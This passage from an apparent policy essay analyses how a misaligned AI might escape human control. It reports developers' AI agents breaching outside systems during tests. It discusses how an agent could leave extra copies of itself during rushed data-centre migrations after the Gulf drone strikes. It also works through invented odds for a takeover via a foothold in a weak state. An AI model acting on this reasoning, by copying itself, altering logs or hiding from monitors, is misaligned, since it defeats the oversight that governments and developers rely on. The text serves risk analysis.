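Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the parliamentary inquiry that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar breach of an Australian site.

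OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the same inquiry that the company now watches models during testing and sets off an alarm if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this was how the company warned the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

In these cases, detection depended more on whether the developer was looking for problems than on the country's own government. If that pattern holds, a ministry in a fragile state that uses a large company's model may have roughly the same chance of discovering a problem as one in Australia, provided that the company tells it. But the agents in these cases do not seem to have tried hard to hide from their developers. An AI that could alter the developer's logs, or that ran from stolen copies elsewhere, might avoid detection by both the company and the government.

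Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems outside human control and identified 12 kinds of signs that outsiders might see. Some evidence is fairly easy to collect, such as transcripts that users publish or signs of an agent doing far more than its task requires. But companies hold many of the most useful records, and outsiders cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence from public sources alone. There has been no confirmed case on which to test the approach.

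Some researchers think outsiders should first look for AI systems that an institution installed legitimately but that then exceed their role, because AI already has the capabilities this requires. They also found that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful, which could happen as easily in a stable state as in a weak one.

### Drones over the Gulf

War can also destroy the computers an AI needs. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third centre in Bahrain. Amazon said the attacks caused structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region went offline. This was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

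Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. Amazon's cloud spreads each region over several zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Two of the three UAE zones failed, so a customer who kept copies in two zones chosen at random had a one-in-three chance of losing access to both.

The UAE is a rich country, not a fragile state, and it has spent heavily to become a centre for AI. War damage there poses a different danger from the collapse of a poor country. Somalia has little compute to bomb or steal, and an AI would go there for the lack of supervision. An AI in the UAE might have a great deal of compute but might suddenly lose it to war damage.

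The more worrying moment could come just after an attack. Amazon urged its Gulf customers to move critical work out of the region, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Companies that move systems in a hurry may give software broad permissions and skip some checks. An AI agent helping with the move could leave an extra copy of itself somewhere, and the people who might have noticed would be busy restoring services. There is no sign that this happened in March, but a rushed move after an attack is closer to the period of heightened vulnerability Christiano describes than a poor state's slow decline is.

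A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would limit how fast any AI could expand. But it might also make governments more reluctant to switch off the AI systems they already had, because they could not easily replace the hardware if something went wrong.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody knows the odds of an AI takeover, so every probability below is invented. They are useful only for showing how the steps combine.

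Suppose a misaligned AI has a 2% chance (*d*) of success if it tries to take over directly in the country that leads in AI. It could instead first try to gain a foothold in a weak state, with probability *f* of success. If it fails, nobody notices, and it makes the direct attempt anyway. If it gains the foothold, the foothold has a 40% chance (*u*) of staying unnoticed long enough to be useful. If people notice before then, they shut the AI down everywhere. An unnoticed foothold gives the AI a probability *h* of success in the leading country.

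The AI's total chance with the detour is (1 − *f*)*d* + *f* × *u* × *h*. The table gives the result for two values of *f* and two of *h*.

| Chance of gaining the foothold | Foothold helps a little (*h* = 3%) | Foothold helps a lot (*h* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

When a foothold in the weak state helps the AI only a little, going there first gives it a lower chance of success than the 2% of a direct attempt. Making the state easier to enter lowers that chance further, because the AI risks exposure more often for too little gain. When the foothold helps a lot, easier entry makes takeover more likely.

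The detour changes the AI's chance by *f* × (*u* × *h* − *d*). Ease of entry, *f*, affects the size of the change but not whether it is a gain or a loss. The detour helps only if *h* exceeds *d* divided by *u*, which is 5% here. A foothold would have to make the AI two and a half times as likely to succeed in the leading country.

Better hiding lowers that threshold. If the chance of staying unnoticed were 80%, the foothold would need to raise the AI's chance of success from 2% to just over 2.5%, rather than 5%. If the chance of staying unnoticed were unchanged but exposure cut the AI's chance of later success to 1% instead of ending it, the threshold would be 3.5%. The scam compounds suggest that a widely known operation can survive for years, though governments would probably take a suspected AI takeover more seriously than fraud.

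But however secret a foothold is, its usefulness depends decisively on *h*, how much it helps the AI elsewhere. The case for weak states as targets has the least support on this point. A site with a few thousand chips would add little to what an AI could already reach inside a large American data centre. A private laboratory or a government willing to sign for weapons might add more.

The result also assumes that the AI must risk everything on the detour. An AI with many copies could send one to look for a foothold while the others prepared a direct attempt. If people discovered that copy but did not connect it to the rest, the AI would lose little, and any help from the weak state would be a gain. Much would then depend on whether the first government to find a strange AI system told other governments, and whether they believed it.
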